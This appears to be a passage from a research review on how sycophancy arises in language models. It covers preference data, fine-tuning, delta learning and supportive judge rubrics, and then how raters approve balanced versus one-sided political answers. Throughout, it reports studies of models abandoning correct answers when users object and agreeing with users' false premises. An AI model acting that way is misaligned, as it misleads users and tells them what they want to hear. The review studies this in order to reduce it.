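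The count does not show how large the tilts were, and some of the positive ones may be harmless. For example, in one of the listed prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one question is about the assistant's favourite colour. The two instructions may also have produced different writing styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment, and that the reward models might have scored responses higher for an encouraging or assertive tone.

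They then checked whether the tilt predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N sampling on a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts that tilted towards agreement and fell on those that tilted towards correction.

This result supports the theory but is not very surprising, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. The new finding is that a tilt measured on answers written to specific instructions carried over to answers that another model wrote without them.

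Shapira and colleagues also report that a version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the fine-tuned version. This is harder to explain, since most prompts tilted towards correction. The tilts towards agreement may have been larger, or the model may have been trained with a reward that had a different tilt. The model was an existing public one, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rewards they measured.

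### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Raters might favour an agreeing answer because it is kinder to the user, even if they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues point out that shared misconceptions should matter most when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because someone who writes a mistaken prompt usually believes the mistake. They conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, makes rewards and models more sycophantic than independent raters would.

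An invented example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 25% of the time. If people who hold the belief rate the answers to their own prompts, the reward gap is about +1.4. If the raters are independent and 30% of them share the belief, agreement wins 41.5% of comparisons and the gap is about −0.3. But if 60% of the raters share it, agreement wins 58% and the gap is positive. Independent rating would therefore work well for uncommon mistakes but badly for common ones.

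No direct test of the conjecture seems to have been published. Comparing the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited doesn't provide one. The agreement margin was much larger in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, than in Community Alignment, but Community Alignment's annotators also wrote many of their own prompts. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, some conversations opened with a set prompt and others with one from the annotator, and the annotator always wrote the later turns. If anything, the small margin in Community Alignment counts slightly against the conjecture, because the annotators often rated answers to their own prompts and still showed almost no overall preference for agreement.

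Researchers could run a better test on the same dataset by comparing the margins for set and self-written opening prompts, which would hold the annotators and their instructions constant. Self-written prompts may cover different subjects from set ones, so a cleaner experiment would have both the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger rate the same answers. Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which would allow rough estimates of preferences on each prompt, as the theory requires. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

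Independent raters might also fail to notice agreement they ought to penalise. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, once without special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The model endorsed the poster's interpretation of events and moral judgments more often as a friend and less often as a therapist. Lay raters who had not written the posts found the versions similarly helpful. By majority vote, they detected only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators both identified.

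These raters seem to have had little preference either way, which is better than in earlier experiments, where people favoured an assistant that took their side. But a reward model trained on these raters' judgments would learn little preference for answers that question the user's account.

### How closely does actual training follow the theory?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed gradual amplification when they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on scores from an AI judge. They first picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote scoring instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

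For each value, they trained one model on a judge that emphasised it and another on a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first models agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%.

By the end of training, all 20 values showed a difference in the same direction, but it was far smaller than the jump from 30% to 72% in the worked example. The difference was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have pushed it above 3 points. That figure is not typical, however, because the researchers had searched for values likely to produce the effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

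The experiment also shows that a tilt can arise without human raters. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with written rules or supervision by models, which would avoid inheriting annotators' biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It describes a reward model fitted to choices that Gemma, a Google model, made with Anthropic's constitution for Claude as its guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

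Shapira and colleagues' theorems treat raters' choice probabilities as known and fixed, although Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' scores can be unstable. The theorems also assume exact optimisation, while a real assistant has limited capacity and its training stops early. They leave out the possibility that strong optimisation exploits a reward model's errors more than any preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations could alter the predicted effects.

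A more basic difficulty is that the theory treats each prompt separately and assumes each has enough comparisons to settle its rewards. In practice, a model applies what it learns from some prompts to others. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in OLMo 3, an open model whose preference data came from other models, not human raters. They used an AI judge to score agreement in the pairs by Shapira and colleagues' definition. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true.

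That is close to ideal data for teaching a model when to agree. On prompts like those, the log-odds are about −2.1, so the theory predicts a sharp fall in agreement with false beliefs. Yet after direct preference optimisation on this data, the model abandoned a correct answer 32% of the time when a user challenged it, up from 12% before.

The result is consistent with the theorems, because the data contained almost no conversations of that kind. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user made a factual correction in just 11. But the result means that a developer could remove every tilt towards agreement from the mixed pairs in a dataset and still get a model that gives in more easily.

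## Is preference data the main source of sycophancy?

Preference data is probably not the main source of sycophancy, at least in the small open models whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. Most of these models' sycophancy is in place before preference training starts, although preference training can make a model abandon a right answer much more readily when a user objects. But the preference labels in the main studies came from models, so the evidence doesn't show what effect human raters' choices would have had.

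### Scores at each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* studies SmolLM3 3B, from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, both from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers ran three tests on the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each training stage.

The first test used 1,000 mathematical and medical questions. Whenever the model answered correctly, a simulated user pushed a wrong answer. Some users only stated the wrong answer, while others claimed expertise, gave an argument or cited an invented paper. In the second test, users described their background and beliefs and then asked which side the model took on a related question, so 50% agreement with the user is neutral. The third test measured how often replies to personal stories and requests for advice protected the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

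| Sycophancy score (%) | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
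| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine rows, it raised the score by an average of about 0.3 points.

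The 92% figure slightly understates the preference stage's importance, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50% on the opinion test. If we count only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 after fine-tuning already had 83% of the tendency to agree that it showed after preference training. Even so, the largest late increase on this test came after preference training, when OLMo 3 gained 11.7 points in its final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The paper doesn't explain why.

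The self-image average can also mislead because it includes validation of the user's feelings but not acceptance of the user's framing. On Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster, preference training made OLMo 3 validate the poster's feelings more often (88% of replies, up from 74%) but accept the poster's framing less often (70%, down from 88%). Since warmth alone is not sycophantic, OLMo 3 may have become less sycophantic about these quarrels even though its score rose.

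Fine-tuning had a bigger effect on emotional validation. Among coherent replies to requests for advice, OLMo 3 validated the user's feelings 47% of the time before fine-tuning and 84% afterwards. Human advisers did so 19% of the time. The 47% figure is rough because only about a third of the base model's replies were coherent and relevant. SmolLM3's agreement with opinions rose earlier, from 71% to 96% during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that uses a smaller and more selective dataset.

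### Which data pointed towards sycophancy?

The same researchers also looked for the training data responsible. For 450 opinion questions, they compared each model's internal activations when it gave the answer matching the user's view with its activations when it gave the other answer. The average difference defines a direction in the model's activations. Pushing the activations along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic, but had almost no effect on OLMo 3 at the layer they used. They then measured how far the training examples lay along this direction.

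*Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that fine-tuning probably exposes models to more sycophancy than preference data does. Fine-tuning examples and preferred answers had similar average sycophancy scores in SmolLM3. The preferred answers scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3, and the fine-tuning examples scored somewhat higher in Tülu 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning.

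That conclusion relies on the direction measuring sycophancy in ordinary text, and some of the highest-scoring examples suggest it may not. One is a maths problem about a farmer, Mr Johnson, weighing his cows, and another summarises an email from someone "pleased with the progress". The researchers noticed that high-scoring data tended to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly measure style.

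Counting examples also assumes that an example teaches as much in one stage as in the other. But preference optimisation depends on the difference between two answers, and by this measure that difference favoured sycophancy. In all three models, preferred answers lay an average of 0.020 to 0.025 further along the direction than rejected ones. For comparison, SmolLM3's fine-tuning data lay 0.025 above the average for all its training data. The differences within pairs are small, and the median for OLMo 3 was zero, but a large volume of fine-tuning data doesn't cancel them.

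### How OLMo 3 learned to back down

Blank and colleagues found that preference training had a much larger effect on the same OLMo 3 model, raising the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 12% to 32%. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong," without naming another answer.

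The preference pairs did not obviously train the model to back down. An AI judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers agreed with a stance the user had taken, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. Blank and colleagues traced the increase in this behavior to the models that wrote the answers.

For about half of the pairs, OLMo 3's developers took one answer from Qwen3-32B and the other from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size, and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred without having anyone compare the two. This is called delta learning because the student model is meant to learn from the difference in quality between the two answers.

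DPO looks for a reward that explains the labels. When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected answer, the reward that fits best is

reward = ln(probability that the preferred writer gives this answer / probability that the rejected writer gives it)

Training therefore favours whatever is more typical of the preferred writer, and this can extend to situations the pairs don't cover. When challenged, Qwen3-32B abandoned its answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time. The ratio of the unrounded rates is about 22.5, and its natural logarithm is about 3.1.

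To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the rates for the two models in each pair accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models backed down.

They also kept Qwen3-32B's and Qwen3-0.6B's answers but reversed the labels, making the smaller model's answers the preferred ones. The trained model backed down at least 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the reversed labels, compared with 12% before this training. The prompts and answers were identical, so the difference must have come from which answers the training favoured.

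However, the reversed model's accuracy on the full set of questions fell to 39%, compared with 58% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because it gave long replies that the test cut off before they reached an answer. It also remained easy to mislead, switching 82% of the time when a user named a specific wrong answer.

Neither the size of the models that wrote the answers nor the ratio between their rates of backing down fully explains the results. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model backed down more often than the larger one (46% versus 27%). A student trained to prefer the smaller model's answers backed down 18% of the time, compared with 12% when the labels were reversed. But two small Llama models backed down at nearly the same rate (26% and 24%), and training on their answers still raised OLMo 3's rate to 22%.

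Contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones also contributed to the increase. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the preferred answers, its rate rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both kinds of answer all raised it to 32% or more. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, out of about 260,000, did not help, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

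This could also explain why the two teams seem to disagree about OLMo 3's preference pairs. The AI judge looked for open agreement and found it equally often in preferred and rejected answers, while the internal direction may have detected fainter traces of the writer. It could also have detected Qwen3-32B's writing style, which may be unrelated to sycophancy.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ mainly in what the simulated user says. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the user always names a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues ran a second version of their test with six challenges that also name a wrong answer, which makes the results comparable.

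| Right answers abandoned (%) | OLMo 3, fine-tuned | OLMo 3, after DPO | Tülu 3, fine-tuned | Tülu 3, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User objects without naming an answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| User names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| User names a wrong answer (*Don't Blame The Preferences*) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 50.9 | 45.1 |

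In Blank and colleagues' test, OLMo 3 already switched its answer almost every time the user named a wrong one after fine-tuning, so DPO could hardly make this worse. The model switched much less often when the user simply objected, which left DPO plenty of room to increase switching. A benchmark whose users always supply a wrong answer would therefore miss most of DPO's effect on OLMo 3.

After preference training, Tülu 3 became less likely to back down in all three tests. Its developers built its preference pairs by having a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool of models, so no single model supplied all the preferred answers. When Blank and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned Tülu 3 on pairs made with OLMo 3's method, the rate at which it backed down after plain objections rose from 11% to between 27% and 29%. The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on how developers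 build the pairs.

A third study separates two behaviours that are easy to confuse. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They measured how far the right answer led a wrong one before the user said anything, and how much of that lead the user's claim removed, which they call the push. A model can switch to the user's answer only if

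push ≥ lead

The push and the lead are both differences in log-odds. A user's guess with a push of 2 can overturn an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5. Training after the base stage made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. A trained model can therefore switch answers less often than its base model even if the user's claim shifts its log-odds just as much. This might be why fine-tuned models scored lower than base models on abandoning right answers in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

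Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Backing down in conversation mostly appeared later in training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could test usually kept their answers. Every later checkpoint backed down more often than its base model, even when both had held the answer equally firmly, and this was already true after fine-tuning. DPO then made backing down less common in Tülu 3 but more common in OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3.

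Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that in most of the training histories they studied, models were already giving way to users who disagreed before fine-tuning. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories on moral questions, such as whether it was acceptable to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and then had the user disagree.

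OLMo 3 7B changed abruptly during mid-training, when its developers added data containing instructions and answers. Just before this, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps of training on the new data, the difference was 59 points. Across 29 of the training histories, all the training after the base model changed this difference by a median of only 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

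The question format may explain part of the difference from Yao and colleagues' results. Huang and Cai's test allowed only two verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so a user who rejected one had in effect named the other. Yao and colleagues' base models also gave way more readily on a set of two-option questions. Another possible reason is that the models in Huang and Cai's test were defending a verdict they had not chosen.

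Average scores may also hide some of what preference training does. Huang and Cai examined which questions each model gave way on. They scored how well each checkpoint predicted the final model's pattern, from 0 (adds nothing) to 1 (predicts it fully). For OLMo 3's standard assistant, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92, so much of the pattern formed during preference training. For its reasoning version, the fine-tuned checkpoint already scored 0.89. Some of the DPO checkpoint's resemblance to the final model is expected, because the two are only one training stage apart.

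### Whose preferences were these?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' choices of training data. Results from the models it studies can't settle this, because human raters did not label those models' preference pairs. GPT-4.1 judged nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, and most of the rest were ranked by the size of the model that wrote each response. A GPT model judged Tülu 3's pairs.

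SmolLM3's preference data consists of the Tülu 3 pairs and a second set labeled with the names Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same two models that wrote many of OLMo 3's pairs. SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are therefore not independent tests of preference training. The data that SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 share may be one reason both came to abandon right answers less often.

The evidence from models trained on human comparisons is sparse, old and mixed. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pre-trained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 using a preference model based partly on crowdworkers' choices.

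The audit of human comparisons found only a weak preference for agreement, but Blank and colleagues' results suggest that human raters could make a model more sycophantic in another way. If raters chose answers purely for their quality, and the models that write better also gave way more often, the preferred answers would come mostly from those models. A student model trained on those answers could learn to give way even though no rater had rewarded agreement. Something similar may have happened when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Training only on the pairs it judged raised OLMo 3's rate from 12% to 21%, and Blank and colleagues suspect that it favoured capable models that were also more sycophantic.

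To separate these explanations, developers would need several sets of labels for the same prompts and answers, one from human raters, one from an AI judge and one based on the sizes of the models that wrote the answers. They could then train the same fine-tuned model on each set and compare how often the resulting models back down. If the human labels and the size-based labels had the same effect, the cause would probably be patterns in the original answers rather than raters' preference for agreement.

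### Can synthetic data pass on older preferences?

The case against blaming preference data has another weakness. Frontier models wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and the frontier models had themselves been through preference training. If human raters had made them more agreeable, a new model could learn that tendency from their example answers during fine-tuning. In a stage-by-stage test, the tendency would then appear to come from fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges this possibility but can't test it, because the frontier models' training recipes are secret.

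Models can pick up habits from text that doesn't display them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes experiments on subliminal learning, in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write data unrelated to owls. A copy of the original model trained on this data acquired the preference too. The effect did not appear when the two models were built on different base models.

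In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the transfer occurred even between different base models. Answers from Qwen models changed both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. One possible reason is that preference training contrasts answers from two sources, which could make a faint difference between them easier to learn. Another is that ordinary answers to users' requests are related to sycophancy, since they might reflect a model's general tendency to comply even when nobody challenges it.

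None of this shows that models back down because of human raters. Qwen3-32B could have picked up the habit from its pre-training text, from example answers or from an AI judge. Models trained on another model's answers also don't simply copy how often it backs down. The version of OLMo 3 that Blank and colleagues fine-tuned on preferred answers backed down 21% of the time, while Qwen3-32B, which had written many of those answers, did so 14% of the time.

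*Don't Blame The Preferences* includes a small check on human preferences, using about 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies. The more popular reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in only 52% to 53% of pairs, and both kinds of reply scored well below the models' training data. This suggests Reddit users have little preference for whatever the direction measures. The check doesn't test inheritance, because people wrote these replies, and the low scores may reflect their style. A company with its own frontier model could test inheritance directly. It could have the model answer the same prompts before and after training on human preferences, then fine-tune a new model on each set of answers.

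### Supportive rubrics and user profiles

The instructions given to an AI judge are another source of agreement. In the training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points compared with instructions that stressed the opposite values.

A model trained with a neutrally instructed judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so about two points of the 2.95-point difference came from stressing the supportive values and the rest from suppressing them. Supportiveness itself produced the largest difference between opposite instructions, 6.0 points. Its instructions told the judge to reward answers that "validate their views" and penalise those that "challenge the user's position". A developer who asked a model to write scoring instructions for a supportive assistant could introduce this bias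 without noticing.

Another of the team's experiments involved no training. Many assistants now store information about their users and add it to the prompt. To test the effect of this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, each in the voice of an invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, with and without a paragraph describing that person.

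Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the increase.

Long conversations had smaller effects. About 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of discussion in a persona's voice raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when someone other than the persona asked the question. The same amount of unrelated science, mathematics and coding material lowered it by 1.5 points. When this material came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

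The 6.97 points can't be compared directly with the 4.2-point average increase from preference training, because the tests and models are different. The profiles were also invented, and were always relevant to messages that the researchers had designed to provoke agreement. A real assistant's memory may be sparse or wrong, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller.

The profile shows how readily a model adapts to its user, but the model must have acquired that tendency in training. Preference data may have contributed, as it did in Williams and colleagues' study, where simulated users' ratings taught a model to treat people differently. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across the 14 models. That spread is more than twice the largest increase a profile caused, so how developers train a model probably matters more than what the assistant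 remembers about its user.

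## Do raters mark down answers that present several views?

On contested political questions, raters score a balanced answer slightly below one that argues for their own side, but far above one that argues for the other side. The same preferences can therefore lead raters to favour or penalise balance, depending on whether they are rating answers to other people's questions or to their own.

Presenting several views challenges a user less directly than correcting them does. If someone who wants more car-free streets reads the case for keeping current access, the assistant hasn't told them they are wrong. They might accept that answer and still resent a correction. Or they might accept a correction about a date but object to seeing their opponents' case presented as reasonable.

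### Ratings of 1,600 political answers

The largest test is in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the PARETO dataset. The dataset covers 20 issues that divide Americans over values more than facts, such as abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. Each issue has ten questions, nearly all taken from Reddit posts. Two of the ten are neutral, and the other eight lean mildly or strongly towards one side.

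Each question had eight answers of about 150 words. Five AI models wrote one each, with no instructions about which view to take. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and a balanced one. The balanced answer acknowledged that people disagree, gave each side a paragraph of equal length, and ended with the trade-offs without choosing a side.

The raters were 7,434 people in the United States. Each gave their own position on four randomly assigned issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale. Stray and colleagues converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means that the average rating was "agree", not that 75% of people approved.

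| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
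| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Raters on each side scored the balanced answer 0.06 lower than the answer arguing their own view. That is about 8% of the agreeing answer's approval, or a quarter of one step on the scale. They scored an answer arguing only the opposing view 0.27 lower, so they minded the opposing case much less when their own appeared beside it.

The balanced answer did worse on some issues, losing 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

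Fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for the balanced answer than for the agreeing one. People evidently found an answer that argued only their side about as fair as one that argued both. Telling annotators to judge fairness might therefore remove the small penalty for balance, but it would not make them favor balanced answers by much.

Participants' comments give some idea of what they valued. Of the comments on highly rated balanced answers, 66% praised the balance and 10% mentioned agreement with the participant's own view. For one-sided answers, the figures were 14% and 36%. Only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, but 45% of the comments with those ratings complained that the answer was one-sided, even though both sides had equal space. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against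 them.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues use these ratings to define political neutrality. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, which they call the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

The definition needs both parts because two sides can rate an answer equally even when another answer would satisfy both more. Grok's default answers scored almost the same with each side, at 0.60 and 0.61, but the balanced answers scored higher with both. The balanced answers were on the frontier for 85% of issues, compared with 5% for Grok's. They came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%.

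People can approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to object when the other side's argument is misleading, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. Their results apply to questions of value, such as car-free streets, and do not show how people would rate an answer that gave "both sides" on antibiotics for a cold.

### Strangers' questions and one's own

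Whether these preferences favour balanced answers depends on how raters and answers are matched. In PARETO, averaged over the two sides, approval was 0.745 for one-sided answers that agreed with the rater, 0.685 for balanced answers, and 0.475 for one-sided answers that opposed the rater.

Suppose first that raters are evenly split and the answers go to them at random. Half the people who read a one-sided answer agree with it, so its average approval is

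(a + d) / 2 = (0.745 + 0.475) / 2 = 0.61

The balanced answer's 0.685 is clearly higher. More generally, if a share q of raters agree with the one-sided answer, balance wins whenever

q < (b − d) / (a − d) = 0.21 / 0.27 ≈ 0.78

Balance therefore comes out ahead unless more than about 78% of the raters are on the same side as the answer.

Now suppose that users have the same preferences, but each writes a question that reveals their view and rates an answer fitted to it. Every one-sided answer then reaches someone who agrees with it, so the average approval of one-sided answers rises to 0.745, which is 0.06 higher than that of balanced answers.

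The rough conversion applied earlier to Cheng and colleagues' live chats suggests how much this could matter in training. If approval ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the agreeing answer would beat the balanced one in about 56% of comparisons, a reward difference of about 0.23. At an optimisation strength of 5, a model that began by giving the two kinds of answer equally often would end up giving the agreeing kind 76% of the time. With an evenly split audience, the same assumption has the balanced answer winning about 57% of comparisons, so the tilt is about as large but favours balance. (How votes from opposed groups combine raises further problems, which the next section takes up.)

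This comparison favours balanced answers in one respect, because ordinary assistants seldom argue a single side as hard as GPT-5.4 did when told to. Claude's default answers averaged 0.67 across the two sides, only 0.015 below the balanced ones. People on the liberal side preferred GPT-5.4's default answer to its balanced one, by 0.72 to 0.69. On these averages, a group of raters more than about 73% liberal would favour the default.

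Live users rate answers to their own questions, while many paid annotators rate answers to questions other people asked. But many people ask about politics without revealing a view, and if a model can't infer which side they are on, it can't tailor its answer to them.

### When the user has taken a side

PARETO's participants did not write the questions, so applying its result to people's own prompts is an extrapolation. People may dislike hearing the other side more when they have just made an argument themselves than when they are reading a stranger's question.

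Raters gave significantly lower approval to answers to charged questions than to answers to neutral ones, and the drop was largest for the models' default answers. This is only a hint, because the comparison combines raters who shared the stance in the question with raters who opposed it, and some may have found the question offensive.

Stray and colleagues' published data would allow a closer test. The data include each question's stance and each participant's position, so researchers could look only at participants whose position matches the question, since they could plausibly have asked it. If the random assignment was even, this would leave ratings of balanced answers from about 1,500 participants.

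A small experiment that did use people's own stated views found no obvious penalty for balance. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people talk with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One version agreed with everything the participant argued, another disagreed with everything, and a balanced version answered each argument with one point for it and one against.

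People trusted the balanced and agreeing chatbots more than the opposing one. This fits PARETO, where raters marked down opposition far more than balance. With fewer than 30 people per version, though, the study could not have reliably detected a gap between balance and agreement as small as PARETO's. The trust measure also included how objective the advice seemed, which probably helped the balanced version. Participants rated their trust only after a further discussion with a person who had been told to disagree with them.

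The opposing chatbot was the least trusted, but 59% of participants changed their stated position after talking to it, compared with 31% for the balanced version and 33% for the agreeing one. The balanced version kept people's trust but didn't make them noticeably more likely to reconsider than the agreeing one did.

By contrast, users resisted Sun and Wang's balanced chatbot more than the agreeing one. People may accept balance more easily in a single short answer than when an assistant repeats it at every turn.

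*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in open online discussions. The answers covered less of that range when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

A check on a model's overall output could miss this loss. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can reflect a population's range of opinion across all its answers while giving each user only the opinion they already hold. Suppose half of a city's residents favour car-free streets and half oppose them, and an assistant agrees with each person who asks. Its answers as a whole match the public's views, but no resident reads an opposing argument. Training on users' ratings of their own conversations could produce this pattern, but so could the other sources of sycophancy,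 such as fine-tuning examples.

### Looking neutral

People may also reward answers for seeming neutral. To test this, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Americans pairs of answers to political questions and asked which way each answer leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views.

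In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted much higher in quality than answers they saw as leaning either way. Hall concludes that people do not want an assistant that echoes their politics.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the same people judged both slant and quality. People may call an answer unslanted because they like it, or miss the slant in an answer that shares their assumptions. This could easily happen, since people in PARETO rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as a balanced one.

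The researchers' other test avoids much of this problem because they changed the answers by instructing models to be neutral. Stanford's business school reports that users found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. Republicans' perceptions of bias changed the most. In PARETO, conservatives also preferred the balanced answer to every model's default, while liberals gained little or nothing from it. Republicans may like the neutral answers partly because the instruction removes a lean they dislike, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would choose a neutral answer over one that leans their own way.

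### How many views do answers cover?

An answer can look neutral and still leave out most of what people think. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models' answers covered different views by asking the people who held them. They asked eight models 60 value-laden questions and recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote down their own view on three of the questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented their perspective.

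The researchers grouped people by how they had voted. An answer covers a group's view if members of that group give it an average rating of at least 4, and a model's score is the average share of views it covers:

coverage = views covered / all views found on the question

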